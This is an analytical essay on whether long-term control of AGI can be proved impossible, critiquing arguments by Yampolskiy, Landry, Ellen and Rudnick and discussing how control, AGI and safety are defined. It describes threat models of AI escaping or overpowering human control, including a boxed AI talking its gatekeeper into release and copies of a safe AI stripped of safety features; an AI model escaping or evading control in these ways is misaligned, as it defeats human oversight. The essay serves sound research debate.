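# Can Long-Term AGI Control Be Proved Impossible by Contradiction?

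## The claim and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and act across many domains instead of one. For more than two decades, researchers have studied how humans could keep such a system from harming them, which they call the control problem. In most of their work, they assume the problem has a solution, but a small group thinks it has none.

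The group claims that if machinery could learn, maintain itself and operate without needing humans, no method could keep its effects on the world survivable for humans over centuries. They also think someone could prove this in roughly the way mathematicians prove that a certain number or procedure cannot exist, by assuming that lasting control exists and deriving a contradiction. A person can believe that AGI is very dangerous, or that its builders will probably lose control of it, without believing either claim.

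### Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen

Computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, complained that AI researchers had skipped this step. To his knowledge, nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He set out to show that it is not. He took the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself into more capable versions, and left the easier ones for later. He grants that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He concludes that humans can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that anything less is not enough when the survival of humanity is at stake.

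The argument depends heavily on that last step. Many things fall short of perfect safety without killing everyone, so a reader who accepts the conclusion about perfect safety still needs a reason to think that imperfect control ends in extinction. Yampolskiy suggests one by comparing lasting AI safety to perpetual motion. He said in 2024 that engineers are in effect promising a "perpetual safety device", which would guarantee that every new version of a self-modifying system is as safe as the last.

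Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, gave a more specific reason. He argues that self-maintaining machinery undergoes a kind of natural selection, which favours whatever changes the planet towards conditions that machines need and humans cannot survive. Landry writes in short split lines, with his own notation and vocabulary, and few AI researchers have worked through his writing. Remmelt Ellen did so over many months with Landry's help, then made the argument known to the AI safety community, chiefly in a long post, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023). Ellen coordinates the "Stop/Pause" projects at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form research teams. He thinks that a verified impossibility result should move money and people from control research to stopping AGI.

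### The recipe and the programme

Ellen starts from the fact that nobody can settle the matter by experiment. Someone could build AGI and watch, generation by generation, whether people die, but extinction does not allow a second trial. The answer therefore has to come from reasoning, and he gives a recipe for it in three steps:

1. Define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe" so that each definition corresponds to something observable.
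2. State the rules that the physical system must obey, whether they hold by definition or are empirically tested laws.
3. Derive, step by step, whether "control AGI" contradicts "stay safe".

The first step is harder than it looks, because researchers use the same words for different things. Some use "controlling an AGI" to mean adjusting its goals so that it lets people switch it off. Ellen uses it to mean correcting the machinery's side effects across the whole outside world, including those nobody monitors. Proving that the second kind of control is impossible would not prove that the first is.

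The post does not carry out the third step. Ellen left out the formal reasoning to keep the piece short, and he conceded that the historical record supports both sides, since flight and a rocket to the moon also once looked impossible. He argued for investigating whether control is impossible and gave reasons to expect that it is. By his account, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had put tens of millions of dollars into technical research that presupposes a solution. He asked whether spending a few million on the opposite hypothesis would be a prudent hedge, which seems a fair question whatever one thinks of Landry.

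One commenter under the post asked where the promised logical necessity was. Ellen replied that the commenter had pictured robots deciding to do something, whereas Landry's argument concerns effects that no machine plans or keeps track of. This distinction corrects a common misreading, but it does not by itself establish the necessity, because other forces might counteract an unplanned pressure in one direction.

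The recipe has since become a small research programme. Ellen described it under its earlier name in *Fundamental Controllability Limits* and gives the current version in *Limits to Control* (2025). Researchers first look for fundamental limits to controlling fully autonomous AI, limits that would hold for any method of causing anything. They then describe ways such AI tends to develop that cannot be sufficiently controlled because of those limits. Finally, they construct impossibility theorems by assuming long-term AI safety and deriving a contradiction with the result of the second step.

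Between the two versions, Ellen changed the wording of the second part from developments that are "impossible to control" to developments that "cannot be sufficiently controlled". The newer wording is better because Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete. A proof therefore has to establish whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary.

The later parts also depend on the earlier ones. If the second part gives only a plausible account of how autonomous machinery would develop, the third part cannot use it to prove a contradiction. Conflict with a plausible account may make an assumption unlikely, but it does not refute it.

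### What a theorem would and would not settle

Four words from logic come up constantly in this debate, and a simple example can explain them. Suppose someone wants to get a wardrobe into a bedroom, and a friend argues as follows. A rigid box cannot pass through an opening narrower than the box's shortest side. The wardrobe is a rigid box whose shortest side is 90 centimetres. The only way into the bedroom is a door 80 centimetres wide. So the wardrobe cannot go into the bedroom.

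The premises are the statements the friend takes as given. The argument is valid, which means that if the premises are all true, the conclusion must be true. One can check validity without seeing the wardrobe. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This one is not sound, because the wardrobe can be taken apart with a screwdriver and so is not a rigid box.

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, by valid steps, from stated starting points. The first premise is a theorem because it follows from the axioms of geometry. The theorem about rigid boxes remains true despite the screwdriver, but it does not apply to this wardrobe. Much of the argument about AGI is similar. Few people dispute the theorems that the impossibility side brings in from mathematics and computer science. They disagree about whether a real AGI, in the real world, meets the conditions of those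 theorems.

Ellen applies the word "sound" to an argument's premises, whereas logicians apply it to the whole argument. In his programme, verifying an argument means checking that its premises are "empirically sound" and its reasoning steps are valid. The two checks are the same under either usage.

### Unsolved, infeasible, impossible

The word "impossible" needs similar care, because people use it for at least three situations. Suppose movers can't get a wardrobe into a room. They may not have found the right angle yet, in which case the problem is unsolved. They may be able to get it in by taking down a wall, which nobody will pay for, in which case a solution exists but is infeasible in practice. Or the wardrobe is rigid, the wall stays, and geometry rules out every angle, which is the only one of the three cases that is impossible in principle.

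Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, distinguished two senses of "impossible" in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The first is that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms. The second is "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky added that he had always used the word in the second sense. That sense covers both unsolved problems and infeasible ones, and it describes the speaker's understanding as much as the problem itself.

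He also explained why the first sense is so demanding. The claim that nobody can build a friendly AI, his term for one that reliably does good, covers every approach anyone will ever think up and every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it. In the same passage he guessed that the problem was probably solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time. So a person can expect disaster and still deny that control is impossible in principle, and Yudkowsky's warnings about AI are not evidence for Ellen's thesis.

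Yampolskiy announced that he would aim at the first sense. He writes that the control problem could be solvable, unsolvable, partially solvable, or undecidable (roughly, no single procedure gets every case right), and that nobody currently knows which with any degree of confidence. This is in tension with his statement, a few lines earlier, that his paper shows the problem to be unsolvable. Perhaps he meant only to describe the field before his contribution. Either way, he promises "arguments as well as supporting evidence" in the abstract, which is less than a theorem.

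Failures of today's AI systems do not prove that long-term AGI control is impossible. AI systems continued to misbehave in 2026. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a list from MIRI, the research and campaigning institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, includes safeguards that users defeat within hours of a model's release and chatbots that feed people's delusions. These cases are evidence about the methods developers now use, not about every possible method.

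Ellen has a different worry about the word "impossible". In *Designing for perpetual control* (2025), which opens with Yampolskiy's remark on perpetual motion, Ellen takes it to mean 100% certain to be false. Many of his readers think nobody should be 100% certain of anything, even the laws of physics, since new observations could always turn up. Ellen calls this a nitpick when human survival is at stake. He says that consistent logic and premises nobody has ever falsified should be enough to act on.

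He is right about this. Nobody funds a perpetual-motion machine in case energy turns out not to be conserved. But his standard is conditional on a derivation that other researchers have checked, from premises about as secure as the conservation of energy. The objection he dismisses would become the main one only once such a derivation existed.

### Where the programme stands

In late 2024 Ellen set up a project to produce the proof. Landry had talked the argument through with Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future who worked for many years at Oxford and had written with him before. Over five conversations the two arrived at the "hashiness model", a toy model of how hard it is to sort a complex system's safe outputs from its lethal ones. *AI Safety Camp 10* (2024), the camp's announcement, introduces it as a model of why AGI "would be uncontainable" and invites volunteers to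 construct the mathematical proof, which did not yet exist.

*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), a call for volunteers, states that dozens of academic results demonstrate limits to control, but that nobody had yet constructed a theorem, in mathematical notation, that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Ellen uses "uncontainability" for the weaker of his two claims, that no guarantee can hold the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. The stronger claim, that extinction becomes practically certain if AGI persists for long enough, was left for later work, although the last part of the programme needs it for its contradiction. Ellen has said elsewhere that he never claimed to have a mathematical proof, and that he and Landry replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning" after readers objected.

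Sandberg's own version of the thesis, given in the same call, is that the more complex and abstract the behaviour one wants from an AGI, the more resources it takes to enforce, until the amount is out of reach. Whether that would make control infeasible or impossible depends on how the required resources grow. If they exceed anything the physical world could supply, control is as good as impossible in principle. If they merely become very large, a richer or cleverer controller might still succeed.

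The team hoped to have at least one paper in draft by April 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), published that September, described the project, by Thibaud Veron, Aybars Kocoglu, Ellen, Landry and Sandberg, as a "first, exploratory step". The project now aimed to understand which parameters matter for controlling an agent and how fast the necessary resources grow, a sensible goal but a much more modest one than a proof.

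The group held a workshop at the University of Louisville on 11–13 June 2025. The announced participants included Yampolskiy, Sandberg and Landry. In *Limits to Control Workshop*, Lummis, Ellen and Veron (2025) invited researchers to map the limitations of AI control and to "formalize and elevate" the topic. Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits to control was titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

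A prospective participant asked whether the workshop would cover AI that wants humans to control it. One of the organisers replied under a later copy of the announcement that the proposed talks dealt more with the agent's environment than with the agent itself. He added that he would not feel safe if his control depended on the agent's cooperation, unless he had very strong reasons to trust its honesty. This is a prudent rule for engineers, but a theorem about every possible AGI must also cover cooperative ones, because a single design that stayed safe would refute it.

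The workshop's reading list included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron. Of the work the programme has promised, this paper is the closest to a mathematical version of the argument. Searches by author and by subject in December 2026 found no such paper. The organisers' page still has only a placeholder for the proceedings, and none of Ellen's forum posts through April 2026 has a title announcing a theorem.

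## What a proof by contradiction has to do

An ancient Greek proof shows that no fraction, multiplied by itself, gives 2. Suppose that one did, and write it in lowest terms as m/n, so that m and n share no divisor greater than 1. Then m² = 2n², so m² is even, and m is even too, since odd numbers have odd squares. Writing m as 2k, where k is a whole number, gives 4k² = 2n², or n² = 2k², so n is also even. But then m and n share the divisor 2, which contradicts the assumption that m/n is in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

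Whoever gives this proof supposes one thing in order to reject it, and relies on other things that nobody doubts, such as the fact about odd squares. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes the general pattern in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*. One combines the assumption with facts one already knows, derives a contradiction, and denies the assumption. A proof against AGI control would go the same way:

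1. Assume that some AGI stays controlled and safe over the whole horizon, meaning the length of time for which control has to hold.
2. Add the other premises, which may be definitions, laws of physics, theorems, or claims about how AGI behaves.
3. Derive a statement and its denial, for example that the AGI's effects stay survivable for humans and that they do not.
4. Reject the assumption in step 1.

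### Proof of negation

Strictly speaking, this is a proof of negation, not a proof by contradiction. The mathematician Andrej Bauer complained in *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010), on his blog Mathematics and Computation, that his colleagues use one name for these two different rules. A proof of negation shows that a statement is false by deriving an absurdity from it, while a proof by contradiction shows that a statement is true by deriving an absurdity from its negation.

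The rule for proof by contradiction depends on the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. Intuitionists, mathematicians who do not accept that law in general, reject this rule but accept proof of negation. They accept the proof about fractions because it only shows that something does not exist.

"Nobody can control AGI over the long run" is also a negative statement, so proving it requires only proof of negation, the rule that both schools accept, and nobody can dismiss such a proof merely because it is indirect. Bauer remarks that mathematicians can often avoid proofs by contradiction but generally cannot avoid proofs of negation. An optimist who assumed that no AGI is controllable and derived an absurdity would have shown, by ordinary logic, that a controllable AGI is possible, but might have no design for one. Nearly everyone in the debate calls both rules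 "proof by contradiction", which does little harm once one knows the difference.

A good proof of negation often does more than reach a contradiction. Scientific American's *In Praise of Proofs by Contradiction that Aren't* uses the example of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that none of them divides, so its prime factors are missing from the list. The primes 2, 3 and 5 give 31, a new prime. The first six primes give 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list. The proof therefore also provides a method for finding primes missing from any finite list.

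MacIver (2018), discussing posts by the mathematician Terence Tao, writes that many impossibility proofs show that no object can defeat all objects, because it would have to defeat itself. One can almost always restate them as "for every object, some other object defeats it", which people outside mathematics tend to find easier to accept. The AGI version would give, for every proposed controller, a situation in which it fails, so a sceptical engineer could try the proof on a favourite design.

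Such a proof already exists for one version of the problem. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, the preprint of his 2022 paper, quotes a theorem that the "global" control problem, keeping every advanced AI from escaping human control wherever it runs, has no solution. Given any AI program that has been verified as safe, someone with access to it and a motive could run it in a virtual machine, copy its instructions, remove the safety features, and spread the altered copy so widely that nobody could recall it. An unsafe version would then exist, but the original program would still be as safe as before. The theorem shows that building one safe AGI does not make all AGI safe. This is a serious problem for governments, but it is a much weaker result than a proof that nobody can control any AGI.

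### Every other premise needs its own support

A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Rescher gives an example with four statements: if A then B, if B then C, if C then D, and not D. Adding A to these gives both D and not D. So A is false, but only, as he puts it, "in the context of this family of givens". Someone who is surer of A than of "if C then D" can keep A and reject that statement instead.

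The essayist Gwern makes the related point that two people can reason correctly from the same "if A then B" to opposite conclusions. One accepts A and concludes B, while the other is sure that B is false and concludes that A is false.

Suppose someone derives a contradiction from a law of physics, a theorem about feedback, a claim that self-maintaining machinery evolves in one particular direction, and the assumption that some AGI stays safe. Few people will give up the physics or the theorem, so the choice is between rejecting the claim about evolution and rejecting the assumption of safety. That choice depends on the evidence for the claim about evolution. That evidence has to be independent of the belief that AGI cannot stay safe, because otherwise the proof would assume its conclusion.

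Premises that are only probable can still limit the probability of lasting control. If the safe-AGI assumption and the other premises cannot all be true, the assumption can be true only if at least one of the others is false. Its probability is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the others is false. With four other premises, each 95% certain, the chance of lasting control is at most 20%. That would be alarming and a good reason to change policy, but it would not be a proof. If each premise is only 75% certain, the limit is 100% and the argument shows nothing.

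### Four conclusions that look alike

People who say that AGI is uncontrollable may mean at least four different things, and proving one often doesn't prove another. Some notation helps distinguish them. Let c stand for a method of control and a for an AGI, which may be a design that nobody has built. K(c, a) means that c keeps a inside the safe set (the world states that count as acceptable) for the whole horizon. G(c, a) means that someone has a guarantee of this, meaning justified assurance in advance. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ¬ means "not".

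| Conclusion | In symbols | With locks and keys |
|---|---|---|
| No one method controls every AGI | ¬∃c ∀a K(c, a) | There is no master key |
| Some AGI is beyond every method | ∃a ∀c ¬K(c, a) | At least one lock has no key |
| Every AGI is beyond every method | ∀a ∀c ¬K(c, a) | No key opens any lock |
| Control may exist, but nobody can guarantee it | ¬∃c ∃a G(c, a), while ∃c ∃a K(c, a) may be true | A key may fit, but nobody can be sure before the door has to open |

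The fact that no single method controls every AGI does not imply that even one AGI is beyond control, let alone all of them. Suppose a building has a red door and a blue door, each with a key that opens only that door. There is no master key, but someone with both keys can open both doors. If somebody welds the red lock shut, no key opens the red door, but the blue key still opens the blue one. Somebody would have to weld both locks shut to make every key useless.

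It is a quantifier shift fallacy to infer "some AGI escapes every method" from "for every method, some AGI escapes it". *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, a University of Arkansas teaching page, gives the example that every class at the university has a teacher, but it does not follow that one teacher teaches every class. The page attributes the same mistake to Thomas Aquinas, because he argued from "each thing at some time does not exist" to "at some time nothing existed".

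This mistake is easy to make because the best-known theorems in this area are about whether one procedure can handle every case. For example, no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, answers with a comparison to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

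Of the four conclusions, only "every AGI is beyond every method" is the exact negation of the assumption that some AGI stays controlled and safe. Ellen's "uncontainability" is closer to the claim about guarantees. That claim could matter a lot in practice, since a government might reasonably refuse to license a reactor whose safety nobody can establish, even if it would never melt down. But something can last without a guarantee. Medieval masons had no theory that could assure them their cathedrals would stand, and the vault at Beauvais collapsed in 1284, but other cathedrals have stood for eight centuries.

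Yampolskiy moves between these conclusions. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable". Summarizing his paper in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, von Wendt and Ellen likewise write that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. These are claims about every AGI, or at least every superintelligent one. In the paper, however, Yampolskiy grants that some types of control are probably possible in certain situations, though partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. These qualified claims would be reasonable in a forecast, but they cannot support the conclusion that "no version" of control is achievable. One reader of the summary asked for weaker claims that matched their support, which seems fair.

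### Rudnick's ten steps

Caleb Rudnick aimed at the strong conclusion, at least for superintelligence. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that humans cannot control a superintelligence in any possible world, so that the idea is as hopeless as a married bachelor. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many general domains. His proof, slightly shortened, has ten steps:

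1. A true superintelligence is essentially more intelligent than all humans.
2. Let x be a true superintelligence.
3. Whoever solves the control problem can in some way limit what x can do.
4. If humans solve it, at least one human can limit what x can do.
5. Whoever limits what x can do is at least as intelligent as x.
6. Assume that humans have solved it, so that at least one human has limited x.
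7. By step 5, that human is at least as intelligent as x.
8. But then x is not truly superintelligent.
9. This contradicts step 2.
10. So humans cannot solve the control problem.

This is a proof of negation that rejects the assumption in step 6. The logic is mostly valid. Step 4 is about a human who *can* limit x, while step 6 is about one who *has*, but this mismatch is easy to fix. Step 1 is true by definition.

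Step 4 has a more serious gap. If humans do control a superintelligence, the controller may be an organisation of thousands of people, aided by instruments and weaker AI systems. No member need be able to limit x alone. Bostrom's definition does not imply that x is more intelligent than the people and their tools combined, so Rudnick would need a further argument to rule out control by such an organisation.

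But the proof depends mostly on premise 5. Rudnick acknowledges this, and raises the best-known counterexample to the general idea behind it, that a controller must always be at least as intelligent as what it controls. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects an ant and makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, then grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. Researchers have found the fungus in the muscles of infected ants but not in their brains, which suggests that it moves the body directly without changing what the ant wants. Nobody thinks the fungus is the more intelligent of the two, so the general idea is false.

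Rudnick accepts this and gives up the general rule. He restricts premise 5 to superintelligences, so the only possible counterexample is something less intelligent that limits a superintelligence. Nobody can produce such a counterexample before a superintelligence exists.

Rudnick says it is unknown why superintelligence should be special, but he makes some suggestions. One is that there may be a threshold, as there seems to be for consciousness, beyond which only intelligence can limit intelligence. He also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text terminal, and another person acted as gatekeeper and would receive $10 for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky played twice and talked his way out both times. This is good evidence that a gatekeeper who can be persuaded is a poor safeguard, but it is not evidence about barriers without a gatekeeper or machines without the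 goal of leaving.

Rudnick's main support is a comparison with chess. No human can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game. A human might win by taking days over each move while the program gets minutes, or by using a stronger computer, but Rudnick counts these as cheating. He then says that the only rules in the contest over control are the laws of physics. But those laws permit both cheats. The people who build an AGI choose its hardware, decide when it runs and for how long, and can set other machines to watch it, so Rudnick's rules allow them to handicap it before the contest begins.

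He also considers two objections to premise 5. The first is that humans could limit an AI before it becomes superintelligent. They might build a "seed AI", a modest system that improves itself, and give it a goal early on. The AI would then have a reason to keep that goal, because it would use the goal to judge whether to switch to another. The usual example is Gandhi, who would refuse to press a button that made him want to kill people.

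The second objection is that a superintelligence might consent. Someone could ask a human mind running on very fast hardware not to harm humans, and it could agree without any logical contradiction. Rudnick concedes that one such case would refute the premise as he first stated it.

He replies by defining control more narrowly. An AI built on Earth cannot affect anything that light from Earth will never reach, so its builders have technically limited it just by building it here. To exclude trivial cases like this, he requires a *significant* limit, one that would not exist without human intervention and that lasts as long as the AI does. He adds "significantly" to premises 3 and 5. He argues that inherited goals and consent fail this test because they last only as long as the AI goes along with them. Brain damage could change Gandhi's values, a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the AI's mind,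 and an AI that consents today could change its mind tomorrow.

Rudnick can reasonably demand that a limit last, since the question is about long-term control, but he has shown only that an inherited goal or a promise *might* not last. His complaint that "we can't know that the limitation will last" is the conclusion about guarantees. His thesis was about every possible world, so it is refuted if there is even one possible world where no cosmic ray hits the wrong bit and the AI keeps its promise to the end.

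The cosmic ray example also rules out too many controllers. Rudnick allows that some still greater intelligence could control an ordinary superintelligence, but cosmic rays could damage that controller's work too. If the mere possibility of failure disqualifies a controller, it disqualifies every controller, however intelligent, and premise 5 no longer depends on intelligence.

By definition no human is as intelligent as x, so premise 5, applied to humans, amounts to "no human can limit a superintelligence", which is what Rudnick set out to prove. This alone is not a fault, because the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion in some sense. The fault is that someone who doubts the conclusion has no separate reason to accept the premise. The general rule would have supplied one, since anyone could test it on parasites, or on toddlers, who limit their parents. But the fungus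 is a counterexample to that rule, and Rudnick kept only the part that nobody can yet test.

His only remaining support for premise 5 is two analogies, the chess comparison and the box experiment, although he says that the proof requires no investigation of the world. So premise 5 assumes the conclusion. The argument is close to valid, but there is little reason to think it is sound.

### The order "Disobey!"

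Yampolskiy's short proof does not depend on who is more intelligent. He distinguishes four types of control, using a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car:

- Under *explicit* control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit* control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under *aligned* control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
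- Under *delegated* control it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, having decided that a workout would help.

He offers a paradox against explicit control, in which an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has again violated an order. He concludes that it is uncontrolled either way.

In standard form, the argument first assumes that a system obeys every possible order. One possible order is "disobey this order", and obeying that order means disobeying it. So there is an order that the system does not obey, which contradicts the assumption. The argument is valid, and its only premise besides that assumption is that somebody could issue such an order.

 

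So the result is sound, but it is not specific to AI, since it holds equally for soldiers, dogs and dishwashers. The philosopher Roy Cook's *Paradox and flowcharts* (Oxford University Press, 2015) discusses the same puzzle in a line from the videogame *Portal 2*, "New Mission: Refuse this Mission!" Klempner's *‘Ignore all rules’ paradox* (2016) classes the command "Ignore all the rules" with "Find me a square circle", because the logical structure of each makes it impossible to obey.

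Yampolskiy says that "Disobey!" differs from "draw a four-sided triangle" because following the first order forces the system to disobey. This difference does not matter for the proof. Nobody can draw a four-sided triangle, so that order also shows that nobody can obey every possible order, yet nobody would conclude from it that art students can't be controlled.

Conflicting orders are a more practical worry. One of Rescher's examples is an instruction to keep the old warehouse intact until the new one is finished, and to build the new one from the materials of the old. Either half could be followed on its own. Several people who share control of an AGI could easily give it a pair of orders like this without noticing. The AGI would need a rule for handling them, as any employee with two managers does, and the rule could be to stop and ask.

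An AGI with that rule would not obey every possible order, but it might obey every order it can consistently carry out, and respond to "Disobey!" by pointing out the contradiction and waiting. The paradox doesn't rule out such a machine or show that it would harm anyone. The machine would fail the test of explicit control but could still stay in the safe set. Yampolskiy says that a machine that precisely follows human orders is undesirable, so his proof that perfect obedience is impossible rules out something few researchers wanted.

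Yampolskiy offers no paradox for the other types of control. His case against delegated control targets Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. He objects that such an AI would serve an imagined future humanity instead of the present one, and that those improved people might decide that nobody should have children. They might, but a possible bad outcome is not a contradiction. He also assumes that any difference between a superintelligence's values and those of humans makes humans unsafe. People are often safe with doctors and pilots whose values differ from their own, so he would have to explain why superintelligence is different.

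Yampolskiy covers implicit and aligned control in a single sentence, as intermediates that trade safety against control "without guaranteeing either". But problems at both ends of a range don't prove there is a problem in the middle. He even describes a middle point, at which people give up some capability in return for some control, and says that such a system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". His remaining objection is that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is possible. Whether that is right depends on how large the risk is and how it adds up over time, and neither can be derived from a paradox about orders.

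Yampolskiy also quotes a much better target for a proof, which Yudkowsky set out for AI that modifies itself. An impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable, or that nobody can knowably tie its goals to the results its programmers intend. Both tasks allow for failure as long as its total chance stays below a low limit, so a stray cosmic ray or an impossible order is not enough to prove either task impossible. A proof that stability cannot be known would rule out a guarantee, but some AI's goals might still stay stable.

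## Defining control, AGI, safety and the long term

Rudnick saved his proof by changing what "control" meant partway through. Ellen's recipe starts with definitions to prevent this. Control, AGI, safety and the long term all have competing definitions, and switching between them can make the impossibility claim obvious or broaden it far beyond what the arguments support.

### Control

Remmelt Ellen bases his definition of control in *Limits to Control* on *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of impossibility theorems by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021). The survey defines a system as any non-empty part of the universe and a state as the condition of the universe. System A controls system B if A can influence B so as to reach the states that A wants.

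This definition is weak because it doesn't specify a probability or a length of time. A rider who gets a horse into its stable once has controlled it under this definition, even if the horse bolts the next morning. Brcic and Yampolskiy use separate terms for staying in desired states. A system has *safety* if it avoids leaving them, and *robustness* if it stays in them despite disturbances. They add that control is not enough for safety, since people often choose unsafe things. The AGI debate is about whether people can both get the world into safe states and keep it there.

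Ellen adds that, in practice, controlling AGI requires detecting, modeling and simulating its effects, comparing them with what one wants, and then correcting them. A thermostat works this way, but a fence keeps sheep in a field without sensing anything. One reader of Ellen's 2023 post suggested an AI equivalent of the fence, built to want the right thing from the start so that nobody would need to correct it. Ellen replied that such an AI would still have to keep checking its model against a world too complex to model completely.

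He may be right, but this is a claim about AGI and needs its own argument. If the definition of control includes tracking and correcting, every limit on feedback becomes a limit on control without anyone having to show that control requires feedback.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines control much more strictly. "Complete control" of an AI means that people can fully predict its actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues, partly from the order to disobey and partly from theorems about computation, that nobody can have complete control of AGI or superintelligence. That is probably true, but by this definition nobody has complete control of a dog either, because an owner can't fully predict what it will do or ensure that it stays safely in the garden in every possible scenario.

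Haider's practical advice is to accept containment that fails at a small rate and focus on detecting and reducing failures. Anyone who thinks this advice could work for centuries has to reject Ellen's thesis, although both write about the impossibility of containing AI.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. Their definition starts from what people want instead of what the AI does. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and nobody can reliably win the lottery without cheating. Control therefore requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to counter whatever gets in the way;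 and goals that do not conflict.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. They can also keep control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without controlling the AI. If a benevolent machine kept people alive but they could no longer choose their own goals, they would be in Ellen's safe set without being in control.

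The definition also affects what an impossibility theorem would mean. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that break the laws of physics, such as travelling faster than light. A proof that nobody can keep AGI safe for centuries would exclude that goal too. Humanity could still be in control by choosing an attainable goal, such as not building AGI, which Ellen recommends.

Some definitions rule out control altogether. Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a self-reproducing system but never command it. By that definition, nobody could control Ellen's self-maintaining machinery or a school class. Chin and colleagues answer that a teacher who understands a class well enough to bring about the desired results has imperfect but meaningful control.

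### AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions. Some forecasters define AGI by its economic impact, others by its autonomy or its ability to automate AI research. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, and deliberately leave out physical skills. An AI could get full marks while depending on people for its chips, electricity and repairs.

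Ellen instead considers "fully autonomous AI", which he defines as any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning new functions from its surroundings, and so maintains and adapts itself, without needing humans or other organic life. A whole economy would qualify if it no longer needed people anywhere in its production chains. Hendrycks and colleagues describe something similar, "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They note that it could arrive before or after AGI.

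A proof about self-sustaining machinery would therefore not cover an AGI that depends on people. Keeping AGI dependent, say on chip factories that humans run, might even be a way to control it. If this worked, it would not be a counterexample under Ellen's definition, because the machine would not be fully autonomous. To extend his conclusion to dependent AGI, Ellen needs the further claim that people will automate everything. In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry makes a similar claim about the step from narrow to general AI. He calls that step only likely, because it depends on market forces and human incentives, so it can support a forecast but not a proof.

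The phrase "needs no humans" does not by itself contain the conclusion, since microbes around deep-sea vents need no humans either and do them no harm. The difficulty comes from how Ellen uses the term in *Deconfusing AI and evolution*. He says that if builders imposed reliable constraints in advance, these would limit the machinery's ability to adapt, arguably so much that it would never become fully autonomous.

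If that were part of the definition, any AI that stayed within reliable constraints would not count as fully autonomous. "Nobody can reliably constrain a fully autonomous AI" would then be true by definition. Ellen wrote "arguably", so he seems to intend a claim about the world. A commenter asked where the trade-off between constraint and adaptability lies, since a limit matters only if a machine cannot sustain itself within it. The same commenter proposed a design in which a core with fixed goals, protected by redundancy, directs other machines that can adapt but are not autonomous. A fair definition has to include this design, and the proof has to show that it fails.

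An older version of the programme's page, for which Ellen borrowed Landry's definitions, attached more properties to the term. Under these definitions, narrow AI acts in a single domain, and its builders fully define its agency. General AI acts in several domains, which Landry takes to imply that it can modify itself, that its basic algorithm is "effectively arbitrary", and that it is "inherently undecidable" whether its builders alone define its agency and intentions.

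Acting in several domains does not imply any of this. In the same interview, recorded on the day OpenAI published its GPT-4 paper, Landry counted GPT-4 as general because it could work across text, images and other kinds of input, but GPT-4 did not rewrite itself. Self-modification and undecidability are extra assumptions, and together they contain part of the conclusion, because if nobody can tell whether the builders determined an AI's intentions, nobody can guarantee its safety by citing the intentions they gave it.

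They do not contain all of it. Someone might guarantee safety another way, such as by limiting what the machine can reach. Parents do not fully define their children's intentions either, and most children do not grow up to endanger anyone. "Undecidable" in the technical sense also applies to whole families of questions, so one cannot stipulate it for a single machine. The newer page leaves the clause out, which is an improvement.

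### Safety

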